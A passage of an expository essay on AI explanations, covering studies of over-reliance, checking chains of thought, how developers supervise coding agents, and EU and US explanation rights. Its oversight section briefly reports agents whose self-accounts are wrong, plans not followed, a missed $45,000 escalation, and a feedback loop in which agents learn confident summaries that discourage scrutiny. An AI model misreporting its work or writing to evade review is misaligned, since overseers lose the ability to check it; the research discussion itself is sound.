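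- For wins in three moves, people did worse after seeing explanations (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window". Applying a rule has to take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule fails this requirement because it is an instruction to find a winning move, which players would look for anyway.

The rule also has to be small enough to learn. Ai and colleagues treat learning as a search through possible sets of rules, and estimate the number of sets as

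mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where n is the number of clauses, m is the number of rule templates, p is the number of basic concepts and j is the largest number of conditions in a template. In this game m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so every extra clause multiplies the possibilities by 32. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the researchers estimated that the online group could handle two clauses, or about 1,000 possibilities. The three-move strategy has seven clauses, or about 34 billion.

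The evidence for this theory is limited. The researchers used the same experiment to estimate the limit and to support it, and a separate group of students was too small to be conclusive. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, which the researchers attribute to adults already knowing the game and schoolchildren being overwhelmed. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) reaches a compatible conclusion, that explanations in logic may not be enough to make a machine intelligible.

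The experiment is still closer to oversight than a survey about trust would be, because a person who can apply the rules to new positions can predict what a program that follows them will do and notice if it plays something else. By this measure, the three-move explanation would have made people worse overseers, even though it accurately described a winning strategy.

### Following explained advice

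Many experiments show people an AI system's prediction and ask them to make a decision. The main worry is over-reliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect output or delegating a decision when that is inappropriate. Its example is a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

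Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 such studies from 27 papers. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) People who received predictions with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received only predictions. If scores follow a bell curve, the smaller difference means that a typical person with explanations outperforms about 54% of those who received only predictions, where 50% would mean no effect.

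Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. In studies with a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. Haag treated excluding more than 10% of participants as a warning sign, and Winikoff excluded 35%. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Counterfactual explanations had an average effect of about zero.

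Haag's measure is the share of decisions that people get right, which can hide a change in how many errors they catch. Suppose an AI system makes 100 yes-or-no predictions, of which 80 are right, and somebody accepts or reverses each one. These invented figures show what a persuasive explanation might do:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
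| Wrong predictions reversed | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 76 |

The explanation improves accuracy but makes the person much worse at catching mistakes. The middle row is relevant to an overseer whose job is to stop rare, serious errors. Haag also excluded studies in which people predicted what a model would do, so the analysis doesn't show whether explanations help with that.

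In the field experiment *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied what people do with wrong advice. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries to a 2024 contest for ideas on global health equity. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and others also saw its written reasons.

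*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that AI recommendations given without reasons improved screeners' decisions about which ideas should advance. Adding reasons made screeners follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions. They were especially likely to follow advice to reject an idea, so they turned down more ideas that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The researchers concluded that screeners were reading persuasive text instead of checking the ideas.

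GPT-4 is now an old model, and the panel can misjudge which ideas are promising. But newer models' explanations have a similar problem. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could not verify a model's answer. Reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made them more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct.

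An explanation can reveal mistakes only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and 90% of its explanations sound convincing, whether the answer is right or wrong. A reader who finds an explanation convincing should still think that the answer has an 80% chance of being right. If only 30% of the explanations for wrong answers sounded convincing, the chance would rise to 92%:

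(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.92

When a model writes equally well in support of right and wrong answers, readers can't tell from the quality of the writing which answers are right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely examining their accuracy or logic.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared an interpretable model with an uninterpretable one at a large fashion company, in a paper titled *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, explains that people who can see how an algorithm works may be more inclined to second-guess it. This complicates Rudin's case for readable models, because people who can inspect a model's reasons can reject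 its correct advice as well as catch its errors.

### Finding the flaw in a chain of thought

People who oversee language models can often read a chain of thought, which may contain a visible error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice flaws planted in such chains. Participants who flagged an error reported much less trust in the model, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as people did when the chain had no error. Written reasoning can therefore protect readers from a bad answer, but only if they notice the error.

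Omissions were the hardest errors to detect. A reader can check a false statement, but has to suspect that something is missing before looking for it. This is a problem for oversight because chains of thought often mislead by leaving something out, as they did in the hint experiments.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes how people look for errors. Some examined the initial plan or the key assumptions, and others looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Many found the reasoning chains too long and disorganized. They had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or jumped between ideas, and some resorted to web searches or their own knowledge. One participant wanted a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors. Reading the chain may add work for someone who has to look up the answer anyway.

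### Supervising software agents

Experiments usually give participants one decision at a time and a reason to concentrate on it, whereas people at work have deadlines and other things to do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise software agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

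The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and divided the work into small tasks. They rarely watched it work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. One estimated that an agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong 10% of the time, even though it sounded very confident. Correcting an agent that had gone off course often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

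The developers mostly discussed reviewing the finished code. This was slow because they hadn't written it, and one compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting. When they asked the agent to fix a problem, it might also change other parts of the program, so they had to review everything again.

They coped by taking shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. They accepted code if it passed its tests, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if the agents agreed.

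Some of these shortcuts are riskier than others. People who rely on the plan assume that the agent followed it, but the supermarket agents sometimes wrote down the right considerations and then made the wrong decision. Tests are better evidence because they run the code instead of relying on the agent's account of it. Like a proof checker, they let people rely on a result without examining how the machine produced it. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and an agent that has misunderstood the task may repeat the mistake in its tests. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests.

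Developers still checked some work closely. One whose code was part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. Others let agents run almost unsupervised on prototypes. This difference seems sensible, although the study didn't measure how many mistakes got through with either approach. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the developers mostly delegated small tasks. Skipping real-time monitoring is riskier when an agent works for hours before anybody looks at the result.

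Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of agents makes people worse at supervising them. Agents ask for permission so often that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they are approving. Plans, tool calls and reasoning appear faster than anyone can review them. Supervising the agent also competes with the user's own work, which the agent was supposed to make easier.

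Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases that require intervention. The Uber operator in Tempe, whose job was mostly to wait for such a case, was streaming a television show before the crash.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny, even if no one intends it.

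Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would not solve the problem, because explanations help only people who have the attention and skill to use them, and continued use of agents erodes both. The point about attention is convincing, since a clearer explanation won't help somebody who has stopped reading. The evidence on lost skill is less direct. It includes self-reports and a study of brain connectivity during essay writing. The best test would follow overseers for months and count the errors they catch. The developer interviews aren't independent support, because Passi co-wrote both that study and this paper.

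### When explanations help

An explanation is most likely to help if checking it takes less work than redoing the task. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) gave domain experts heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a prediction. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with heatmaps than with predictions alone. This is a large improvement compared with Haag's small average effect, probably because an expert can look at the highlighted area and quickly judge whether the model has found something real.

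The inspection rover's picture of an obstacle is also easy to check. A planner's claim that no better route exists is harder to check, because a person has to search for a better route. Ai and colleagues' result for one-move wins is consistent with this pattern, since following the rule took as much work as finding the move without it.

The explanation also has to be short enough to use. The best evidence is the study of the three-move strategy, which measured performance and found harm. Winikoff's results also support this, but they concern trust. Shortening an explanation can be unsafe, however, because omissions are hard to notice. An operator can read "Gate reads closed" quickly, but also needs to know that the caretaker has reported a jammed switch.

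Overseers need some knowledge of their own to check an explanation against. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research showing that non-experts are more prone to over-rely on AI because they are less able to judge whether an answer is correct. It also cites findings that causal explanations helped people recognize when an AI system was unreliable, and that people were more likely to question a decision when its visual and written explanations conflicted. In Palod and colleagues' study, people had nothing to check the model's reasons against, and the reasons made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

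An explanation that could expose a biased decision is also no use if the person responsible doesn't want to see it. Alex Chan asked participants to act as loan officers for a private lender. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the participants willingly used an AI system's predictions, but avoided explanations when their financial incentives conflicted with fairness. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever approves an agent's output should not benefit from approving it.

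Some of their other proposals would protect the overseer's time and attention. An organization could require approval only for consequential actions, group related changes into one review, and rotate people between tasks. It could also have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's, so that their first judgment is independent. People may not enjoy this, as Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. That is another reason not to judge explanations by how much people like them.

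Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors in the first month and 9 of 20 in the sixth, the organization has direct evidence that oversight is getting worse, even if the reviewer's trust and satisfaction haven't changed. It could respond by giving the reviewer a break, a different assignment or more training. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the scores in performance reviews.

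## What explanations do laws and technical standards require?

A person refused a loan by a machine can rarely read its logs or question its developers, as an overseer usually can, and so depends on what the law requires the lender to disclose. EU law now contains at least three rights to an explanation, and US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Separate rules cover what robots and cars must report or record.

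### A phone contract for €10 a month

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. In one case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. CK asked how the agency had reached this result.

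The agency sent CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the result that had cost her the contract. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian court decided in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency added nothing, and a court in Vienna had to work out what CK should receive. Its expert proposed this minimum:

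- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received on each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- a list of the scores that the same formula produced in the six months before and after CK's

With the first four items, CK could have calculated her own score, so the explanation would have been sufficient. The list of other scores would have helped her check that the explanation was faithful.

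The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether the law required all this. The Court answered in February 2025 that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this duty, because most people could not understand it. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its system is complex.

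The Court also suggested that the Vienna court might find it enough of an explanation to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for another year."

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. If the agency's real assessment differed from the score it sent CK, it has to explain the difference. The ruling doesn't require a sufficient explanation, and a counterfactual usually isn't one. The ruling also covers only part of warrant. A separate right of access lets CK check that the agency's data about her are correct, but the ruling doesn't require the agency to show her that its formula predicts who will pay.

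The agency had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that EU law doesn't allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes a different outcome in the United States, where courts in the *Loomis* case let the maker of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, keep its algorithm secret because the decision also had a separate rationale.

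### When is a score a decision?

The operator refused CK a contract, but the agency had to explain the score. This division of labor could have left a gap in the law, because the agency could say that it only calculated a number, and the operator could say that it didn't know how the number was calculated.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it accepts, changes or ends a contract. Whether a company draws strongly on a score depends on the facts of the case, so a bank that treats it as one consideration among several might fall outside the rule.

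The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive avoids this question for loans by giving consumers a right to an explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), member states had to put the directive into national law by November 2025, and its provisions apply from November 20, 2026.

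The directive also requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, such as income and expenses. An applicant who learns that a lender counted friends' debts could therefore object to the use of that information, without having to show that it was wrong.

"Logic" can still mean either a *global* explanation, which describes how much each factor matters across all cases, or a *local* one, which describes what mattered in one case. In Górski's example, income has half the total weight in a model, but credit history decides a particular application. Before the CK ruling, an Amsterdam appeal court had required only the global weights. The Court of Justice has since described a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result, so global weights alone are probably no longer enough.

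### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't simply reply that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary requires the lender to give factors it actually considered and to include every principal reason. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

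A lender with a scoring system has to work out which factors were the principal reasons, and the commentary accepts more than one method. These invented figures show how much the choice can matter:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among people who barely passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Years in current job | 10 | 30 | 32 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 35 | 36 |
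| Years at address | 15 | 18 | 20 |

Suppose the lender gives two reasons. If it compares the applicant with people who barely passed, the largest shortfalls are in years in the job (20 points) and debts (15). If it compares the applicant with everybody, the largest shortfalls are in years in the job (22) and income (20). Both answers name factors the lender scored, but an applicant who hears the first might pay off a debt, and one who hears the second might look for better-paid work.

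The notice is less usable than the Court of Justice's counterfactual would be, because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of employment" without saying how long would have been enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a copy and dispute any errors, but checking the formula is harder, as it is in Europe.

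Regulation B makes no exception for complicated models. A lender that uses a neural network must meet the same requirement to give specific reasons as one that uses a handwritten scorecard, and has to find a reliable way to extract those reasons from the model.

### The AI Act's delayed duties

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a third European right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organization bases on output from certain "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring, assessing creditworthiness and pricing health insurance. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organization must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

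Article 86 covers decisions that aren't fully automated, so a manager who rejects a job applicant on the basis of an AI system's ranking still owes an explanation. But the article applies only where no other EU law already provides the right to one. Górski concludes that people refused credit will have to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead.

Article 13 also requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and they must remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Overseers may still miss errors even when a system meets these requirements.

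Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponed rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amendment postpones three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. According to the timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, provisions without their own date have applied since August 2, 2026. Article 86 therefore seems to apply already, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them don't apply until December 2027. A company could argue that no system legally counts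 as high-risk until then. A rejected job applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

The act will also generally exempt operators of systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless a system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most AI agents count as AI systems under the act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The supermarket agent that should have escalated a $45,000 order would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, since Annex III doesn't list buying groceries. Gardhouse et al. also find the act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people.

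### What a robot or car has to record

None of these rights would help the resident whose parcel is late because the gate's switch jammed. Annex III doesn't include delivery robots, and the robot chose its route without evaluating the resident's personal data. Rules for physical machines mostly concern what the machines record and what their makers tell users and investigators.

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, describes how transparent an autonomous system is to different groups. It has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. The scale for users is roughly as follows:

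| Level | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | A description of how the system works, with example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training that lets the user rehearse such situations |
| 3 | On request, an explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an account of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user and the situation |

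The coffee agent's answer about its staff card is the kind of explanation level 3 requires. The waste-inspection rover's dry runs, which show an inspector why it can't go to a waypoint, are closer to level 4. A robot that answers questions well but keeps poor records could score 4 for users and 1 for accident investigators.

The standard defines transparency as passing on information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action and meaningful to the person who receives it. This covers faithfulness and usability. It doesn't require the explanation to guarantee the action, or the machine's beliefs to be well founded. It also doesn't set the level of transparency a given machine must reach, so a buyer or regulator has to choose one.

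Binding EU rules for robots are in the Machinery Regulation, most of which applies from January 2027. Machinery with "self-evolving" behavior, the regulation's term for systems that learn, must be able to record data about its software's safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must keep the data for a year and give them to the authorities on a justified request. The July 2026 amendment also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The European Commission must instead add the act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, and they are due to apply by August 2028.

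An *event data recorder* in a car stores data from the seconds around a crash, including speed and braking. The EU requires one in new cars. The US doesn't, but it regulates what a recorder must store if a manufacturer installs one. In December 2024, the US road safety agency adopted a rule lengthening the time before a crash that a recorder must cover from 5 seconds to 20.

The second kind, a *data storage system for automated driving*, helps establish whether the car or the driver was in control. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires it to record when the lane-keeping system turns on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency maneuver or has a serious failure. Each entry includes the time and, for some events, the reason.

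Neither of these recorders has to store how the car classified nearby objects. In the Tempe crash, they could have shown that the automated system was driving and that it braked too late. Investigators learned about the changing labels and discarded tracking history from Uber's own data, which went far beyond these requirements.

### Does a rule-based decision comply more easily?

Measured against the four tests, the rules are strongest on faithfulness and usability:

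| Rule | Faithful | Sufficient | Warranted | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as applied to CK | Required | Not required | People can check their data | Required |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Implied by the duty to explain the logic | Not required | Information must be relevant and accurate | Required, with a right to a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Implied by "main elements" | Not required | Not required | Required |
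| US credit notices | Required | Not required | People can dispute credit reports | Partly: specific reasons, but not how they counted |
| IEEE 7001 | Required | Not required | Not required | Depends on the level chosen |
| Vehicle recorders | Required for the listed events | Not required | Not required | For investigators |

A rule-based system's decisions are easier to explain. Suppose a lender refuses any loan that would bring an applicant's debt payments above 40% of income. An applicant earns €2,000 a month and would have to pay €900, or 45%. The lender can explain, "Your payments would be €900 a month, and our limit at your income is €800." This explanation is faithful, sufficient and easy to follow, and it includes the counterfactual. If a neural network with hundreds of inputs had refused the loan, the lender would probably need a second program to find the reasons, and would then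 have to show that those reasons were correct.

The advantage shrinks when there are many rules. A trace of 200 rules is the "detailed description of all the steps" that the Court of Justice found inadequate, and even the path through a small decision tree can contain conditions that did not affect the decision. The lender would need a program to pick out the ones that mattered.

Some learned models are also easy to explain. In a typical credit scorecard, a program learns how many points each factor is worth, and anyone can add them up. Górski cites research showing that banks tend to choose these simpler models when they are accurate enough. CK's score may have been simple too, since the court's expert thought that a formula, her values and a list of ranges would explain it. The main obstacle to explaining it was that the agency wanted to keep its method secret.

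Systems with hand-written rules are still subject to the law. The AI Act's new list of technologies for accrediting inspection bodies puts expert systems in its first category, and the GDPR applies to automated processing whatever the technique. The Machinery Regulation's duty to record safety decisions, however, covers only systems that learn. It would therefore not apply to the delivery robot's three rules, although they produce a trace with almost no extra effort.

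Explicit rules have no advantage in providing warrant. The applicant might ask why the limit is 40% and not 45%, but the lender's knowledge base would not contain the reason, just as MYCIN's contained no explanation about tetracycline and teeth. Under European guidelines quoted by Górski, companies should explain why they consider each category of data pertinent, which would provide some of this justification. A lender with a learned model may find the applicant's question easier to answer, because it can report how often past applicants with similar scores failed to repay.

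### Can an explanation reveal a wrong decision?

SmarterArticles reports that a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic work meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) attempts to connect them, ranking explanation methods by how well their properties match the act's requirements. A legal explanation may address an "average" customer rather than the individual who receives it, the paper notes, so it can satisfy the law and still confuse that person.

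Górski argues more broadly that much of what companies provide is a "regulatory fiction", which formally complies but gives people nothing they can use. Most technical methods of explanation were designed to help engineers improve a model. Górski and a colleague tested some of these methods by showing lawyers passages of text with the most influential parts marked, and the lawyers weren't sure what to make of them.

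Górski wants companies to provide a justification instead. It would set out the facts of the case and the relevant laws and contract terms, and show how they support the decision. Górski compares this to a court judgment. People expect judges to give reasons based on the law, not to report which of their neurons fired or how their attention shifted.

This would help with warrant, which the current rules largely neglect. But a justification that doesn't have to match the system's reasoning could easily be invented after the fact. An appeal court can overturn a judgment if the reasons don't support it, whereas a lender could have a language model write a persuasive justification for any refusal, and most applicants would never see it tested. CK's agency also gave an account that sounded reasonable. A justification is therefore valuable alongside a faithful explanation, but not in place of one.

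Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even a faithful explanation may not reveal whether a decision was wrong. They examined three popular methods: counterfactuals, Anchors, and LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex model's behavior around one case.

Suppose a lender refuses someone who earns €30,000 a year and explains that it would have approved the loan at €30,100. The applicant objects that two people so alike should get the same decision. If the applicant is right, the lender's decision is wrong at one of the two incomes. But the wrong decision might be the approval at €30,100, in which case the refusal was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such conflicts between an explanation and a sound intuition show only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case. With LIME, the conflict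 may show only that an estimated probability is wrong, not that any decision is.

They propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself:

1. **Disagreement between equally good models.** A lender could have trained many models that fit its data equally well. Suppose 70 out of 100 refuse the applicant and 30 approve. If the applicant deserves the loan, 70% of the models are wrong, and if not, 30% are wrong. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person.
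2. **Incorrect data.** If the lender's file contains someone else's debt, and the model approves the loan once the debt is removed, the lender's own model supports the applicant.
3. **Evidence that the model ignored.** A student whom a program accuses of cheating may have dated drafts that show the work is genuine. The caretaker's report about the jammed switch is evidence of this kind.

The second and third are good grounds for reversing a decision, but the first seems weaker. If 70 of 100 equally good models refuse an applicant, that is a reason for a person to review the case, but it doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake. The calculation also assumes that the data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model.

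This result is limited because Freiesleben and colleagues ask only whether a decision is correct by the lender's own standards, and set aside objections to the standards themselves. Suppose a woman is refused a loan, and a counterfactual explanation shows that the lender would have approved the same application from a man. The explanation is evidence of unlawful discrimination whether or not the model's prediction was accurate, so she doesn't need to prove that she would have repaid the loan.

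### Contesting a decision with partial information

One reply to these criticisms is that people don't need a complete explanation to contest a decision. The GDPR also gives them the right to have a person intervene and to express their point of view. An explanation may be enough if it shows the applicant where to look, because a reviewer can then examine the file, and a court can inspect a formula that the applicant isn't allowed to see.

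Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a higher standard by defining contestability as having enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke the decision. A single counterfactual often falls short of this, especially when the cause is an error in the data or the calculation. Suppose a lender's file on an applicant wrongly includes someone else's debt. The lender could truthfully say that an extra €5,000 of income would have been enough for approval, but this would give the applicant no reason to suspect that the file is wrong.

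They suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of questions. The applicant could ask what the model would decide if they had no debts, learn that it would approve the loan, and send proof that the debt belongs to someone else. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access and say people should also be told what data the lender used. Neither proposal requires anyone to understand the whole model. A lender with a rule-based system could easily answer such questions by changing one fact and running the system again, but a learned model can answer them too.

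The applicant would still have to think of the right question and find the evidence. A reviewer also has to be willing to disagree with the machine's result. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Górski cites, officials accepted the results of automated risk assessments without further insight into how the system had reached them, and the assessments discriminated against families.

Contesting a decision can also take far more time than the decision is worth to the person. CK had won in an Austrian court by October 2019. More than five years later, the Court of Justice sent her case, which concerned a contract for €10 a month, back to Vienna, where a judge still had to decide what the agency should tell her.

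## Should machines explain themselves better than people do?

CK had a right to an explanation because a machine had scored her. If a clerk had refused her application on a hunch, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would not have applied. Some lawyers and philosophers find this odd, since a clerk's hunch is at least as hard to examine as a credit score.

### The case for equal standards

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) starts with the explanations that American law and custom require of people. Society usually demands an explanation when a decision affects someone else, there is something to gain from learning that it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. Even then, practice varies. A judge has to explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness.

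When people have to explain a decision, they are mostly expected to say which factors affected it and how, not to describe the signals between their neurons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think machines can usually meet the same demand, because an engineer can change one input at a time, such as an applicant's income, and see whether the output changes. They recommend holding machines to a similar standard as people for now. A lower standard would let people use machines to avoid accountability, and a higher one could waste effort on explanations from devices like toasters.

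Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make a more ambitious argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can observe the process that produces a person's decision, including the person who makes it.
2. We accept people's decisions anyway if they give ordinary reasons, such as which considerations mattered most.
3. Machines can give reasons of this kind.
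4. What a decision-maker owes depends on the stakes, and it makes no difference whether a person or a machine decides.
5. We should therefore ask machines for ordinary reasons and no more.

Zerilli and colleagues give the example of Mary, who stays home on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. A catalog of her brain states would be a far longer and much less useful explanation. Similarly, an insurer's program could show a driver that fewer trips at night would have earned a lower rate. Zerilli and colleagues allow, however, that stricter rules for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

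### What people know about their own reasons

A lot of evidence supports the first premise. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 people chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

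Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's accounts of what had influenced them closely resembled outsiders' guesses. They concluded that people often explain a choice by applying a general theory of why anyone would make it. The theory may be correct, but people don't get it by observing their own thinking.

One could object that each person saw only one arrangement of the stockings and so could not have discovered the effect of position. Experiments on *choice blindness* avoid this problem, because the researchers know what each person chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained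 their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

The effect extends from faces to moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people rate moral statements in a survey, then secretly reversed two of the statements. When participants discussed their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

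Explanations like these are as unfaithful as the worst chains of thought, but the tasks were quick and mostly unimportant. A judge who spends a week deciding a sentence and writes down reasons along the way may explain the decision more faithfully, although Zerilli and colleagues cite research in which prejudicial publicity affected judges about as much as jurors.

People also seem to overestimate how well they understand each other. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues blame this mistake for people being more suspicious of algorithms than of other people.

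But if people's explanations are unreliable, we could trust those explanations less instead of asking less of machines. Institutions already do this to some extent. Many clinics require doctors to keep notes on each visit. In some areas of US law, including employment, decision-makers must justify their decisions if statistics show that those decisions disproportionately exclude a race or gender. We often check people's reasons against other evidence, so the second premise understates what we ask of them.

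### Four reasons to ask more of machines

One program can make the same mistake about many people. In the late 2010s, the Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes how it estimated fortnightly income by dividing annual income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The algorithm would assign them $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, and could calculate that they owed money. A court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people.

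Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people, such as supreme court judges, also make decisions for millions, and that the high stakes justify a stricter standard for them too. The Australian case supports this reply, since an official who told clerks to average incomes by hand would have done the same harm. The same remedy would also have worked. Vredenburgh notes that publicizing the general method let people correct their debts without knowing how the program had handled their own file. Scale is a good reason to publish the rules behind any mass decision, whether people or machines apply them.

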